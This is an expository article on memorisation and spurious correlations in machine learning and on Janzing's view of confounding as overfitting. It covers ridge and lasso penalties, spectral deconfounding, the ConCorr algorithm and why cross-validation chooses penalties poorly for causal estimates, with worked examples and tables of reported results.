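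*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts the results as support. The survey adds that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare features separately can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

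### What happens when training suppresses memorisation

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memorisation by penalising it. They gave each training image a second, random label and added an output layer that learned to predict this label from the network's internal representation of the image. The layer can predict the label only if the representation identifies the individual image. They then used a penalty to train the rest of the network to make the random labels unpredictable.

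On ImageNet, the added layer predicted about 70% of the random labels when there was no penalty. Penalising this raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. The size of the dataset seems to matter, because the penalty didn't help on small subsets of ImageNet either. The penalty helped considerably when the researchers added wrong labels, but in a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, it left the network unable to classify the rare ones correctly.

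A penalty on the final layer moved some memorisation to earlier layers, and a penalty on every layer suppressed it throughout the network but didn't improve test accuracy. The gain on ImageNet therefore doesn't show that a network would be better off without any memorisation. Becker and colleagues suggest that in small samples, the features common to a class may be shared only by chance, so a network that cannot memorise individual images has to rely on those chance features.

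### How memorising exceptions can protect a false rule

Feldman's theory concerns subgroups that the rest of the data reveal little about. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study exceptions that a better rule would have covered. They use the example of a cow and camel classifier trained on photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. The background is a spurious feature, which means it correlates with the label in training but not in later use.

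In one simulation, the background matches the label in 90% of the training cases and half of the test cases. The animal always determines the label, but the background has a larger scale, so training increases its weight faster. The model soon classifies the typical 90% of training cases correctly using the background alone.

The rest of the training depends on the exceptions. With the usual classification loss, an example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of its correct label. The typical photographs now have p close to 1 and barely change the weights, while a cow on sand has p close to 0 and has nearly the maximum effect. If the animal is the only other input, the exceptions increase the weight on the animal until it outweighs the background, and the model also classifies new exceptions correctly.

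But real photographs also contain details that no other picture has. By putting weight on those details, training can raise p to 1 for each cow on sand without changing the predictions for other pictures. The pull then disappears, so the weight on the animal has no reason to grow. New photographs lack the memorised details, so the model relies on the background.

Bayat and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for linear models trained on very large samples with a vanishingly small penalty. If the spurious feature (the background) is strong enough and each example has many irrelevant details of its own, the model classifies all its training data correctly but classifies almost every new case by its background. This happens even when the background matches the label in only slightly more than 50.1% of the training cases. Without those details, the same training produces the correct rule.

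Memorisation-aware training (MAT), a proposed remedy, uses predictions from networks that have not seen the example. Two networks each train on a random half of the data and then classify the other half. Suppose the held-out prediction for an image of a cow on sand is 10% cow and 90% camel. During training, MAT adds the logarithms of these probabilities to the new model's scores for "cow" and "camel". "Cow" therefore starts 2.2 points behind, and the model needs other evidence to make up the difference. If a cow on grass has a held-out probability of 90%, "cow" starts 2.2 points ahead, and the model gains little from using the background.

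The researchers tested MAT on two image collections and two text collections. Waterbirds contains images of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, which correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the misleading cue. In CivilComments, the task is to judge whether a comment is toxic. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land. All the methods used group labels to select the final model, but none used them for training.

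| Data | Ordinary training: average / worst group | MAT: average / worst group | Best other method: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 90.4% / 88.1% | 90.5% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 92.4% / 90.5% | 88.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 79.4% / 74.6% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% / 69.5% | 84.3% / 74.0% | 70.3% |

MAT improved worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, though it lowered average accuracy on three. With no group labels even for model selection, it reached only 68.1% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, against 67.2% for ordinary training. An existing method that uses the same pair of held-out networks to identify likely exceptions reached 72.2% on CivilComments and came within a percentage point of MAT on the other three datasets. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the held-out predictions rather than the way MAT uses them.

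### Why larger models can make a shortcut worse

A larger network can memorise more exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while giving rare groups extra weight in training, a common way to protect them. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Large networks with zero training error exceeded 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models large enough to reach zero training error.

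They explain this by the number of examples a model must memorise under each rule. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 photographs have a misleading background, and that in 1,000 the animal is so blurred or hidden that its visible shape suggests the wrong label. A model that interpolates has to memorise 500 pictures if it uses the background and 1,000 if it uses the animal. Each memorised picture adds roughly the same amount to the squared norm of the weights, so the minimum-norm solution favours the background. The same preference for small coefficients makes overfitting benign in other data, but here it selects the wrong feature.

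Giving the exceptions extra weight cannot correct this once the model fits them perfectly, because their loss is zero whatever the weight. Discarding typical examples can help because, if 500 pictures of each kind remain, a model that uses the background still has to memorise 500 pictures, while one that uses the animal has to memorise only about 100. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data in this way and reduced the worst-group error to 15.1%, with an average error of 11.1%.

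A stronger L2 penalty also lowered the worst-group error of large models, but it reduced their average accuracy. This is probably because the penalty discourages the models from memorising the exceptions, which then still have some training error, so their extra weight affects training again. An ordinary penalty can therefore reduce a model's reliance on an association that more data of the same kind would not remove.

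The effect of model size depends on the training method. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) examined networks trained without extra weight for rare groups and found that larger ones generally did no worse on the group with the lowest accuracy. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pre-trained networks did better on that group. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier found that without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

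Memorisation also does not explain every failure on exceptions. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues switched off up to three neurons at a time in a network trained on Waterbirds. This changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on the rare groups but by about 2 points at most on the common ones, which suggests that a few neurons store many of the exceptions. But before any neurons were switched off, the network classified only 48% and 70% of the training images in the two rare groups correctly, compared with 36% and 57% of the test images, so it had not learned many of the exceptions, let alone memorised them. *FairDropout* (2025) provides more direct evidence that memorisation does harm, since switching off the neurons that memorised a rare example improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

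### What decides between help and harm

Memorising an unusual example helps when similar cases will appear later and the rest of the training data does not explain them. It hurts when training would otherwise have pushed the model to learn a rule that covers the example.

The strength of the individual details affects that pressure. Bayat and colleagues fitted regression models to data with equally noisy outcomes but different amounts of irrelevant variation in the inputs. When this variation had a standard deviation of 0.0001, the model learned the true curve and used the irrelevant inputs only to fit the remaining noise. At 0.001, it learned only part of the curve, because it could also fit much of the rest using the irrelevant inputs. In the linear formula above, a tenfold increase in s makes ds², the hidden penalty on the useful input, a hundred times larger. With no irrelevant variation,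 the model had to bend the curve through every noisy point, which ruined its predictions.

Suppressing memorisation helps only if the data contain enough evidence for a better rule. A network that cannot memorise individual pictures can still learn what cows look like from thousands of pictures of cows on varied backgrounds. But if there are only a dozen such pictures, nearly all showing cows on grass, preventing memorisation may make the network rely on the grass even more.

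Memorising a single photograph of a cow on a beach could help or hurt. If the photograph shows a breed that appears nowhere else in the collection, memorising the animal's appearance helps the network recognise other cows of that breed. If the network instead memorises a scratch on the lens, the photograph doesn't help with any future case and no longer pushes the network to rely on the animal's appearance. The training error is zero in both cases, so only testing on new pictures of cows on sand would reveal the difference.

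## Why can a false causal conclusion be treated as a kind of overfitting?

More photographs would eventually include other cows on beaches, but more data of the same kind would not weaken a confounded association. Janzing still argues for using a small-sample penalty against it, because hidden causes closely match training examples. His mathematics needs one small correction, and his conclusion depends on how the hidden causes act. With other kinds of hidden cause, the same penalty shrinks the real effects and leaves the false ones almost unchanged.

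### The same error from two sources

Janzing compares two situations in which the outcome is y = x·a + e. In the first, e is unrelated to the inputs, but the researcher has only a finite sample, in which the two correlate by chance. In the second, the researcher has unlimited data, but a hidden common cause makes e vary with the inputs. Least squares gives the same expression in both:

- a + (covariances among the inputs)⁻¹ × (covariances of the inputs with e)

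With unlimited data, the added term is the confounding error g. In a finite sample without confounding, it is the error from statistical overfitting. Ridge and lasso act on the sum, so they treat the added term the same way whatever its source. Akbar and colleagues describe confounding bias as a property of the data and statistical bias as a property of the estimator. Janzing accepts that the two problems are conceptually different and claims only that the arithmetic can be the same.

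Suppose three training examples have inputs that differ from their average by 1, 1 and −2, and outcomes that differ from the true causal line by 2, −1 and −1. The products of these paired differences add up to 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, and the squared input differences add up to 6, so least squares overstates the coefficient by 3/6, or 0.5.

Now suppose there are unlimited data and three independent hidden causes, each with a variance of 1. One unit of each changes the input by 1, 1 and −2 respectively, and directly changes the outcome by 2, −1 and −1. The covariance of the input with e is again 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, the variance of the input is again 6, and g is 0.5. Each hidden cause corresponds to one training example in the small sample. More examples would shrink the small-sample error towards zero, but no one can add hidden causes to shrink this one.

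### When the two errors have the same distribution

Janzing's Theorem 1 generalises this example. Let there be ℓ independent hidden causes. A table M lists how strongly each of them affects each input, and a list r gives its direct effect on the outcome. M has one row per hidden cause, just as a table of training data has one row per example. The theorem assumes that

- M comes from the same distribution as the input tables of samples with n examples
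- r comes from the same distribution as the noise in those samples
- the causal coefficients a come from the same distribution in both situations
- the number of hidden causes ℓ equals the sample size n

Then, apart from a fixed rescaling of the sample, a and all the covariances have the same joint distribution in both situations. The proof is short because the covariances are MᵀM and Mᵀr in the confounded case, and in the small sample they are the same products with the input table in place of M and the noise in place of r. Ridge and lasso use the data only through these covariances, so with the same penalty they estimate a equally accurately, on average, in both situations.

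The number of hidden causes therefore plays the same role as the sample size in ordinary regression. If d inputs are unrelated to the outcome, least squares on n examples still fits a share d/n of the noise on average. Likewise, if r has no preferred direction, d inputs pick up a share d/ℓ of the influence of the ℓ hidden causes on the outcome. Ten inputs would pick up half of this influence with 20 hidden causes, but only 1% with 1,000.

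This model almost always produces confounding in any one world, because M and r are fixed there and Mᵀr is almost never zero, as the example with three hidden causes shows. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers suspected that the model contains no confounding, since every random quantity in it has an average of zero, but that average is taken across many imaginary worlds. The theorem also describes how a method performs across many such worlds, so it guarantees nothing about a particular dataset.

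### Why both errors gather where the inputs hardly vary

The idea came from an earlier paper, *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models* (2018), in which Janzing and Schölkopf looked for a sign in the data that a regression's coefficients are not causal. They found that overfitting to a pure-noise outcome produces the same pattern of coefficients as pure confounding with n − 1 hidden causes (one fewer than the sample size, because the researcher subtracts the average).

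Hidden influences and sampling noise both produce the largest coefficients in low-variance directions, because least squares divides a component's covariance with the outcome by its variance. If the inputs cause the outcome and nothing else interferes, that covariance is the causal coefficient times the variance, so the division gives the causal coefficient. In Janzing's model, a hidden influence of strength h produces a typical error of h/√v in a direction with variance v, just as noise with a standard deviation of σ produces a typical error of σ/√(nv) in a small sample of n observations.

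Larger coefficients in low-variance directions can reveal a false effect only if the true coefficients don't follow the same pattern. Janzing and Schölkopf appeal to the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that the process generating the inputs carries no information about how they affect the outcome. The causal coefficients should then be no larger in low-variance directions than elsewhere.

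Even when the principle holds, the pattern does not distinguish chance from confounding. Janzing and Schölkopf simulated ten inputs that affected an outcome without any confounding, and applied their test for confounding to samples of different sizes. With 20 examples, the test usually detected confounding that wasn't there. Small p-values were still too common with 100 and 1,000 examples, and occurred about as often as they should only with 10,000. Janzing and Schölkopf say this may be regrettable, but it also means that a single method can detect coefficients that don't show the true causal influence, whatever the reason.

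Which directions have low variance also depends on the units of the inputs. For example, age in months has 144 times the variance of age in years. Janzing warns that rescaling every input to the same variance is not a general solution, because if the inputs are uncorrelated, it gives every direction the same variance and erases the pattern.

### The case for keeping the penalty with unlimited data

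Janzing keeps the penalty per example, written here as q = λ/n, fixed as the sample grows. Even with unlimited data, ridge regression therefore still multiplies the least-squares coefficient in a direction with variance v by v/(v + q).

His justification is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from assumptions about which values are likely before anyone sees the data. It appears as Theorem 2 in the preprint and without a number in the published paper. Suppose the causal coefficients vary around zero with variance τ², and the part of e that the inputs can predict varies around zero with variance h² in every direction, once each direction is scaled to unit variance. Then, given everything that unlimited data can show, the most probable causal coefficients are the ridge coefficients with

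- q = h²/τ²

This is the textbook rule λ = σ²/τ² with confounding in place of noise. Lasso has a similar justification if most causal coefficients are close to zero and a few are large.

We can check the rule in a single direction. The least-squares estimate is the sum of the causal coefficient, which has variance τ², and an error, which has variance h²/v. The best fraction of the estimate to keep is the fraction of its variance that comes from the causal coefficient, τ²/(τ² + h²/v), which equals v/(v + h²/τ²). The table shows the result for τ = 1 and h = 0.1, which give q = 0.01.

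| Variance of the direction | Typical error of least squares | Share of the coefficient that ridge keeps | Typical error of ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 99% | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 9% | 0.95 |

The same figures apply to an unconfounded sample of 100 examples with a noise variance of 1.

The largest improvement, from 3.2 to 0.95, brings the error only slightly below 1, the typical error from setting the coefficient to zero without looking at the data. In the directions where confounding causes the largest errors, the penalty mainly keeps the estimated effect from being large and recovers very little of the real effect.

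### A bound on the error under interventions

Janzing also carries over a result from statistical learning theory. A generalisation bound guarantees that a model's error on new data is, with high probability, no more than its training error plus a term that grows with the variety of models under consideration. His causal version does the same for the step from observed data to interventions. The hidden causes may affect the inputs in any way, including non-linearly, but they must affect the outcome by simple addition, with effects drawn at random. Then, for every model in the class at once,

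- error under interventions ≤ error on observed data + 2b√(Vβ(D + 1)/ℓ)

The symbols on the right have the following meanings:

- V is the variance that the hidden causes contribute to the outcome.
- ℓ is the number of independent hidden causes.
- b is a limit on how far any model in the class may be from the correct causal prediction, measured as a standard deviation.
- D, the correlation dimension, counts the independent ways in which the models' predictions can correlate with the hidden causes. For linear models it is at most the number of inputs.
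- β is a safety margin greater than 1. The bound fails with a probability of at most e^((D + 1)(1 − β + ln β)/2). Janzing writes n instead of D + 1 here, but this n is not the sample size.

Both versions of the paper omit the factor of 2 because the proof drops it when expanding a square. The exact expressions that Vankadara and colleagues give for the two errors confirm that it belongs there.

A model's error on observed data is its distance from the correct causal prediction plus the hidden influence. Squaring this sum produces a cross term equal to twice the covariance of the two parts. A model can lower its observed error by making this term negative, which means using the inputs as a proxy for the hidden causes. This advantage disappears under an intervention, which breaks the link between the inputs and the hidden causes. The bound limits how large the advantage can be. On average,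 a random direction in ℓ dimensions has only (D + 1)/ℓ of its squared length in any given set of D + 1 dimensions, so a simple class of models can reproduce little of a hidden influence with many parts.

With ten inputs, V = 1, b = 1 and β = 3, the bound has a less than 1% chance of failing. The added term is 0.11 with 10,000 hidden causes but 1.15 with 100, which is more than the whole variance of the hidden influence, so the bound is then uninformative. Janzing says the bound offers qualitative insight but little practical help, because nobody observes ℓ, D or b. It also supports ridge regression only indirectly. Shrinking a linear model's coefficients can reduce b, but it leaves D unchanged because the model can still use every input.

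Janzing illustrates the bound with inputs that are identical to the hidden causes. The regression then gives a + r, which may be far from a. The same NeurIPS reviewer called this paradoxical, since anyone who observes the inputs also observes the confounders and should be able to adjust for them. But adjusting requires comparing people who have the same value of the confounder and different values of the input. If every well-off person drank wine and nobody else did, recording everyone's social status would not help us estimate the effect of wine.

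### What the penalty shrinks

A simpler calculation shows which associations a fixed penalty per example removes. Suppose a feature occurs in a fraction p of all examples, never together with another feature, and that the outcome is higher by c when it is present. With unlimited data, c includes any confounding, so it equals a + g for this feature. Ridge minimises p(c − w)² + qw², which gives the weight

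- w = pc/(p + q)

This is the same formula as for k patients taking a supplement, with k = pn and λ = qn. In a hospital dataset with a million patients, a feature with p = 0.01 occurs in 10,000 of them. Chance can no longer explain an apparent effect of five days, but a penalty of q = 0.01 still halves the estimate.

| Feature | p | True effect | Apparent effect c | Weight at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
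| Rare and confounded | 0.01 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Rare and causal | 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Common and causal | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Common and confounded | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4.9 |

The formula doesn't include the true effect, so the penalty halves the associations for both rare features and leaves a false effect of 4.9 for the common confounded feature. Raising q to 0.5 would halve that false effect, but it would also halve the effect estimated for the common causal feature.

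Calling confounding a kind of overfitting is therefore only useful if false effects are concentrated in rare features and low-variance directions. Janzing's model ensures this. If the typical confounding error for a feature with p = 0.01 is 5, the typical error for one with p = 0.5 is about 0.7, because errors are proportional to 1/√p. The common feature with a false effect of 5 would be very unusual in his model, but it need not be unusual in a real hospital. A standard drug that doctors give to half of their patients, mostly the sicker half, would be such a feature.

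### Hidden causes that act on many inputs

*Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018) assumes a different kind of confounding, in which a few hidden causes each affect many inputs. Its main example is genetic studies, where a person's ancestry may be related to thousands of genetic variants and also to the outcome.

Suppose there are 99 measured inputs, each the sum of a shared hidden cause and its own independent variation. The hidden cause and each of the separate variations have a variance of 1. None of the inputs affects the outcome, which rises by one unit for each unit of the hidden cause. Least squares then gives every input a false coefficient of 0.01. These small errors add up when several inputs change together. If somebody raises all 99 inputs by one unit, the model predicts a rise of 0.99 in the outcome, when the true change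 is zero.

The false effect lies entirely in the direction in which all the inputs rise and fall together. The inputs have a variance of 100 in this direction and 1 in each of the other 98. A ridge penalty of q = 1 keeps 100/101 of the coefficient in the shared direction, so the false prediction only falls from 0.99 to 0.98. The same penalty keeps half of the coefficient in the other directions, so if one of the inputs did have a real effect of 1, ridge would cut it to about 0.5.

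Ćevid and colleagues therefore do nearly the opposite of what Janzing recommends. Before fitting a lasso model, they transform the data to reduce the variation in the strongest directions. Their Trim transform limits the spread in every direction to the median spread. In the example, it reduces the standard deviation of the shared direction from 10 to 1, so the false pattern accounts for a hundredth as much variance as before. Lasso can then drop many tiny coefficients and keep a few large ones. Ćevid and colleagues prove that if each hidden cause affects many inputs and only a few inputs have real effects, the error in the coefficients shrinks as fast as it would for lasso without confounding.

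*Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) applies the idea to gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding many small corrections one after another. According to the paper, the transformation reduces the overlap between the false coefficients, which it leaves unchanged, and the directions that a regularised method fits most easily. In this setting, the confounding lies in those directions.

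Both approaches describe the inputs as mixtures of hidden sources. The example's 100 sources are the shared cause and the 99 individual variations. In Ćevid and colleagues' model, only the shared cause affects the outcome directly, whereas in Janzing's model all 100 sources do so with similar strength, which puts most of the false effect into the 98 low-variance directions. A direct effect of an input's individual variation produces the same data as an effect of the input itself, so researchers can't tell from data on the inputs and the outcome which description is right and have to decide from knowledge of the subject.

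### How a penalty can create a false effect

The penalty can also introduce a causal error that least squares would not have made. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies data that include both the real cause of the outcome and other inputs that correlate with that cause but have no effect. In a photograph of a boat, for example, the boat is the cause and the blue background is a correlated input. If there are enough examples for an ordinary least-squares fit, least squares on average gives the background no influence on predictions, but adding a ridge penalty gives it some.

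An example with two inputs is enough to show why. Each input has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and only the first affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 1. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives the following weights.

| Penalty per example q | Weight on the cause | Weight on the other input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 |
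| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The false weight rises to a maximum of 0.31 at q = 0.44 and then falls, because a very strong penalty pushes all the weights towards zero. But its share of the total weight keeps growing and reaches almost half at q = 10. The cause can be told apart from its companion only by the difference between the two inputs, which varies little. Ridge shrinks the weights most along this low-variance direction, so it spreads the effect over both inputs, much as it splits a weight between exact copies.

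Bombari and Mondelli measure this in larger models by keeping a picture's background, replacing the object with one from an unrelated picture, and calculating how much the model's output still varies with the original label. They prove that, under certain conditions and with many more examples than inputs, the λ that gives the best predictions on new data from the same source lies in the range where this false dependence is positive and still increases with λ. An analyst who chooses λ by cross-validation would therefore introduce some false dependence. On new data where boats still tend to have blue backgrounds, this dependence accompanies better predictions.

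Leaving out the penalty doesn't always prevent a false dependence. Bombari and Mondelli found a substantial one in two-layer neural networks trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, even with almost no penalty. They explain it with a simplified network in which only the last layer is trained. When this network is very wide, its predictions match those of a linear regression with a positive penalty, even if its own penalty is zero.

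This result is consistent with Janzing's theorems. The inputs include the real cause and nothing hidden confounds them, so h is zero and his rule would set q to zero. But the result shows that adding a strong penalty as a precaution, without evidence of hidden confounding, can turn a correct causal model into a wrong one.

### Janzing's warnings and the reviewers' objections

Janzing calls his set-up a "toy model" and says he chose the simplest case over the most realistic one. In the preprint, he asks readers not to quote his result without its strong assumptions. He also warns against using it to justify blindly inferring causes by regularising strongly. Vankadara and colleagues, who build on his work, call his model of confounding "highly constructed".

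In the general case, he expects stronger penalties to help mainly when any confounding would create complex dependences that a heavily regularised model treats as noise. They don't help when a single hidden cause raises many inputs together, because the dependence this creates is simple. They do harm when a hidden cause masks a real effect. Here a + g is smaller than a, so any shrinkage makes the estimate worse. Vankadara and colleagues describe this case with a negative confounding strength.

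The analogy has some support outside Janzing's model. Vankadara and colleagues point to a large literature in which training a model for the worst of many possible changes in the data is equivalent to penalising large coefficients. For example, if a model has one input x with weight w, and x may be off by up to ε in a new case, the largest possible error is |y − xw| + ε|w|, so a smaller weight reduces the error that the change can add. But this protects against changes of limited size in any direction, and doesn't show which associations are causal.

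One of the three NeurIPS reviewers called the paper excellent and praised it for not overstating its contribution, but asked whether the causal penalty always has to be larger than the one chosen by cross-validation, and whether non-linear models behave the same way. The most critical reviewer objected that the paper doesn't specify which assumptions would make the causal coefficients fully recoverable, and doesn't give practitioners a sensitivity analysis to check how much confounding could remain. The conference's summary of the reviews described the insight as original and included a request for more about its practical consequences.

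Remaining confounding is the most serious objection for anyone who wants to use the method. The right penalty depends on h and τ, and therefore on the strength of the confounding the analyst is trying to remove. Janzing estimates that strength with the method from 2018, but *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues, 2022) shows that this estimate does not generally converge to the correct value. For the drug that doctors give mostly to sicker patients, a penalty of q = 0.01 would change the estimated effect from 5 extra days in hospital to 4.9, and the regression output would not show that the true effect is zero.

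## How can the penalty be chosen when held-out data do not show the error?

A penalty reduces confounding only where the false effects lie in low-variance directions, and even there an analyst has to choose its strength. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the same hidden causes affect the held-out cases, so a confounded model predicts them well. The analyst can instead estimate the amount of confounding from the pattern of the fitted coefficients, or set some inputs by experiment and choose the penalty whose fitted model best predicts the results.

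### Why cross-validation picks the wrong penalty

Suppose a model has one input with a variance of 1, a causal coefficient of 1 and a confounding error g of 1. With unlimited data, least squares gives a coefficient of 2, and ridge regression with a per-example penalty of q gives 2/(1 + q). The table shows the resulting errors, excluding the part that no coefficient can reduce.

| Penalty per example q | Coefficient | Extra error on held-out data | Extra error under interventions |
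|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 0.11 |

Cross-validation selects the penalty with the lowest held-out error, which here is q = 0, the value with the largest intervention error in the table. With a limited sample it would select a small positive q, because a little shrinkage reduces the effect of sampling noise. As the sample grows, that q falls towards zero and moves further from the penalty that gives the causal coefficient.

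In ordinary regression, held-out examples have new noise, so a model that has fitted the old noise predicts them badly. In Janzing's model of confounding, the hidden causes take the place of the training examples, so the equivalent test would need new hidden causes with new effects. This requires data from a different distribution, such as a second hospital where doctors prescribe differently. Methods that use several environments need such data.

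Janzing also rules out information criteria, which choose a model by weighing its fit against its complexity. These criteria require the sample size, and the counterpart of sample size here is the number of hidden causes, which is unknown.

### Estimating confounding from the coefficients

Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis*, proposed a measure of confounding strength:

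- ζ = |g|²/(|a|² + |g|²)

Here |a|² is the sum of the squared causal coefficients and |g|² is the sum of the squared confounding errors. ζ is 0 when there is no confounding and 1 when the inputs have no effect. If there are many inputs, and a and g are unrelated, the denominator is close to |a + g|², which anyone can calculate from the fitted coefficients.

A hidden cause can make ζ large while adding almost nothing to the covariance between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose the only real effect is a coefficient of 1 in a direction with a variance of 1, so it produces a covariance of 1. A hidden cause adds a covariance of 0.01 in another direction with a variance of 0.01. Least squares divides the covariance by the variance and gets a false coefficient of 1 in that direction, so ζ is 0.5, although confounding accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the squared covariance. Janzing and Schölkopf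 also define a measure for the covariance, but they focus on ζ because it shows how wrong a causal reading of the coefficients would be.

To estimate ζ, the method that Janzing and Schölkopf published in 2018 uses the tendency of confounding to inflate coefficients in low-variance directions. In a direction with variance v, the squared coefficient is on average τ² + h²/v, where τ is the typical size of a causal coefficient and h the strength of the hidden influence. Without confounding, the average is the same in every direction. The method finds the ratio h²/τ² that makes the observed pattern most probable, and then calculates

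- ζ = (t × h²/τ²)/(1 + t × h²/τ²)

where t is the average of 1/v over all directions.

Suppose 20 inputs have ten principal components with a variance of 1 and ten with a variance of 0.01, τ is 1, and h is 0.1. The squared coefficients then average 1.01 in the high-variance directions and 2 in the low-variance ones. An analyst who saw exactly these averages could calculate that h²/τ² = 0.01. Since t is 50.5, ζ is 0.505/1.505, or about 0.34.

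Real coefficients scatter widely around such averages. If they follow a normal distribution and there is no confounding, the average in the low-variance directions will still be at least twice the average in the high-variance directions in 14% of data sets. With a hundred directions of each kind, this would happen in fewer than one in a thousand data sets, so the method needs many inputs.

In simulations with 10 to 100 inputs and 10,000 examples, the estimates of ζ broadly followed the true values and improved slowly as the number of inputs grew. They were most accurate when ζ was close to 0 or 1. A related test for confounding usually detected it only when ζ was above about 0.6. Janzing and Schölkopf advise trusting the method more for whether confounding exists than for the exact value of ζ, but an analyst needs that value to set a penalty.

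Many inputs also require many examples, because a small sample makes the low-variance directions look even less variable than they are. Rendsburg and colleagues show that with d inputs and n examples, the value of t calculated from the sample is too large by a factor of about 1/(1 − d/n). For 30 inputs, the value is about 3% too large with 1,000 examples, but about 2.5 times the correct value with 50. The estimate of h²/τ² is generally wrong too, and the size of the error depends on the number of hidden causes.

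Their corrected estimator converges to the true ζ as the numbers of inputs and examples grow in proportion, provided there are more examples than inputs. They don't know how fast it converges, so they can't say how accurate it is for a sample of a given size. The proof also still assumes that neither the causal coefficients nor the hidden influences favour any direction. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no estimator of this kind can work, because there are no low-variance directions in which false coefficients could concentrate.

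The 2018 method can fail completely under a different kind of confounding. In the earlier example of 99 inputs that share one hidden cause and have no effect on the outcome, every fitted coefficient is false and ζ is 1. But the false coefficients lie entirely in the direction with the most variance, which is the opposite of the pattern the method uses to detect confounding. Its estimate of ζ would therefore be exactly 0, even with unlimited data.

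The 2017 paper had already shown that a single hidden cause can push the false coefficients towards the direction with the most variance or the one with the least, depending on how the rest of the inputs' variation is spread. Janzing and Schölkopf designed a separate method for this case, which estimates both ζ and how much of the inputs' variation the hidden cause explains. They recommend using it on fewer than 1,000 examples only if there are no more than about ten inputs. An analyst has to decide in advance whether to expect one hidden cause or many, because the data on the inputs and the outcome don't show which is the case.

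### From the estimate to a penalty

Janzing's algorithm, ConCorr (for "confounder correction"), uses the 2018 estimate to choose the penalty for ridge or lasso:

1. Rescale every input to a variance of 1, if desired.
2. Calculate the covariances and the least-squares coefficients.
3. Estimate ζ from them.
4. Multiply the sum of the squared least-squares coefficients by 1 − ζ, which gives an estimate of |a|².
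5. Increase the penalty until the sum of the squared ridge or lasso coefficients falls to this value.
6. Return those coefficients.

In the example with 20 inputs, the squared least-squares coefficients add up to 30.1, and multiplying this sum by 1 − ζ gives 20. The squared ridge coefficients add up to 20 when the penalty is about q = 0.004, which keeps 71% of each coefficient in the low-variance directions.

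This penalty is weaker than the one Janzing's own Bayesian rule gives. That rule sets q to h²/τ², which is 0.01 here, and keeps only half of each low-variance coefficient. The best guess at an uncertain coefficient is usually smaller than the coefficient itself, so a model whose coefficients are as large as the true ones has shrunk them too little. In the low-variance directions, the average squared error is 1 for least squares, 0.59 for ConCorr and 0.50 for the Bayesian rule.

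Janzing tested the algorithm on simulated data with 30 inputs, drawing the strength of the causal effects, the hidden influences and the noise at random each time. For any set of coefficients b, he calculated

- relative error = |b − a|²/(|b − a|² + |a|²)

For least squares with unlimited data, the relative error equals ζ. A model with every coefficient set to zero always has a relative error of 0.5. Janzing counted a result as a success if the method's relative error was at least 0.05 below both 0.5 and the error of least squares, as a failure if it was at least 0.05 above either, and as neither otherwise.

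| Method | No confounding, 50 examples: success / failure | Confounding, 1,000 examples: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| ConCorr, ridge | 63% / 11% | 69% / 8% |
| ConCorr, lasso | 61% / 16% | 55% / 13% |
| Cross-validation, ridge | 65% / 21% | 8% / 56% |
| Cross-validation, lasso | 72% / 15% | 15% / 54% |

Without confounding, the two ways of choosing a penalty did about equally well, although both sometimes shrank too little when the least-squares error was very large. ConCorr works here because its estimate of ζ also reflects overfitting.

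With confounding and 1,000 examples, cross-validation usually failed. It applied so little shrinkage that its results were close to least squares, which is worse than a model with every coefficient set to zero whenever ζ exceeds 0.5. This probably accounts for most of the failures. Janzing had to increase the number of iterations in the software to get near the best held-out error, because the default settings stopped at a stronger penalty, which would have been better for causal purposes.

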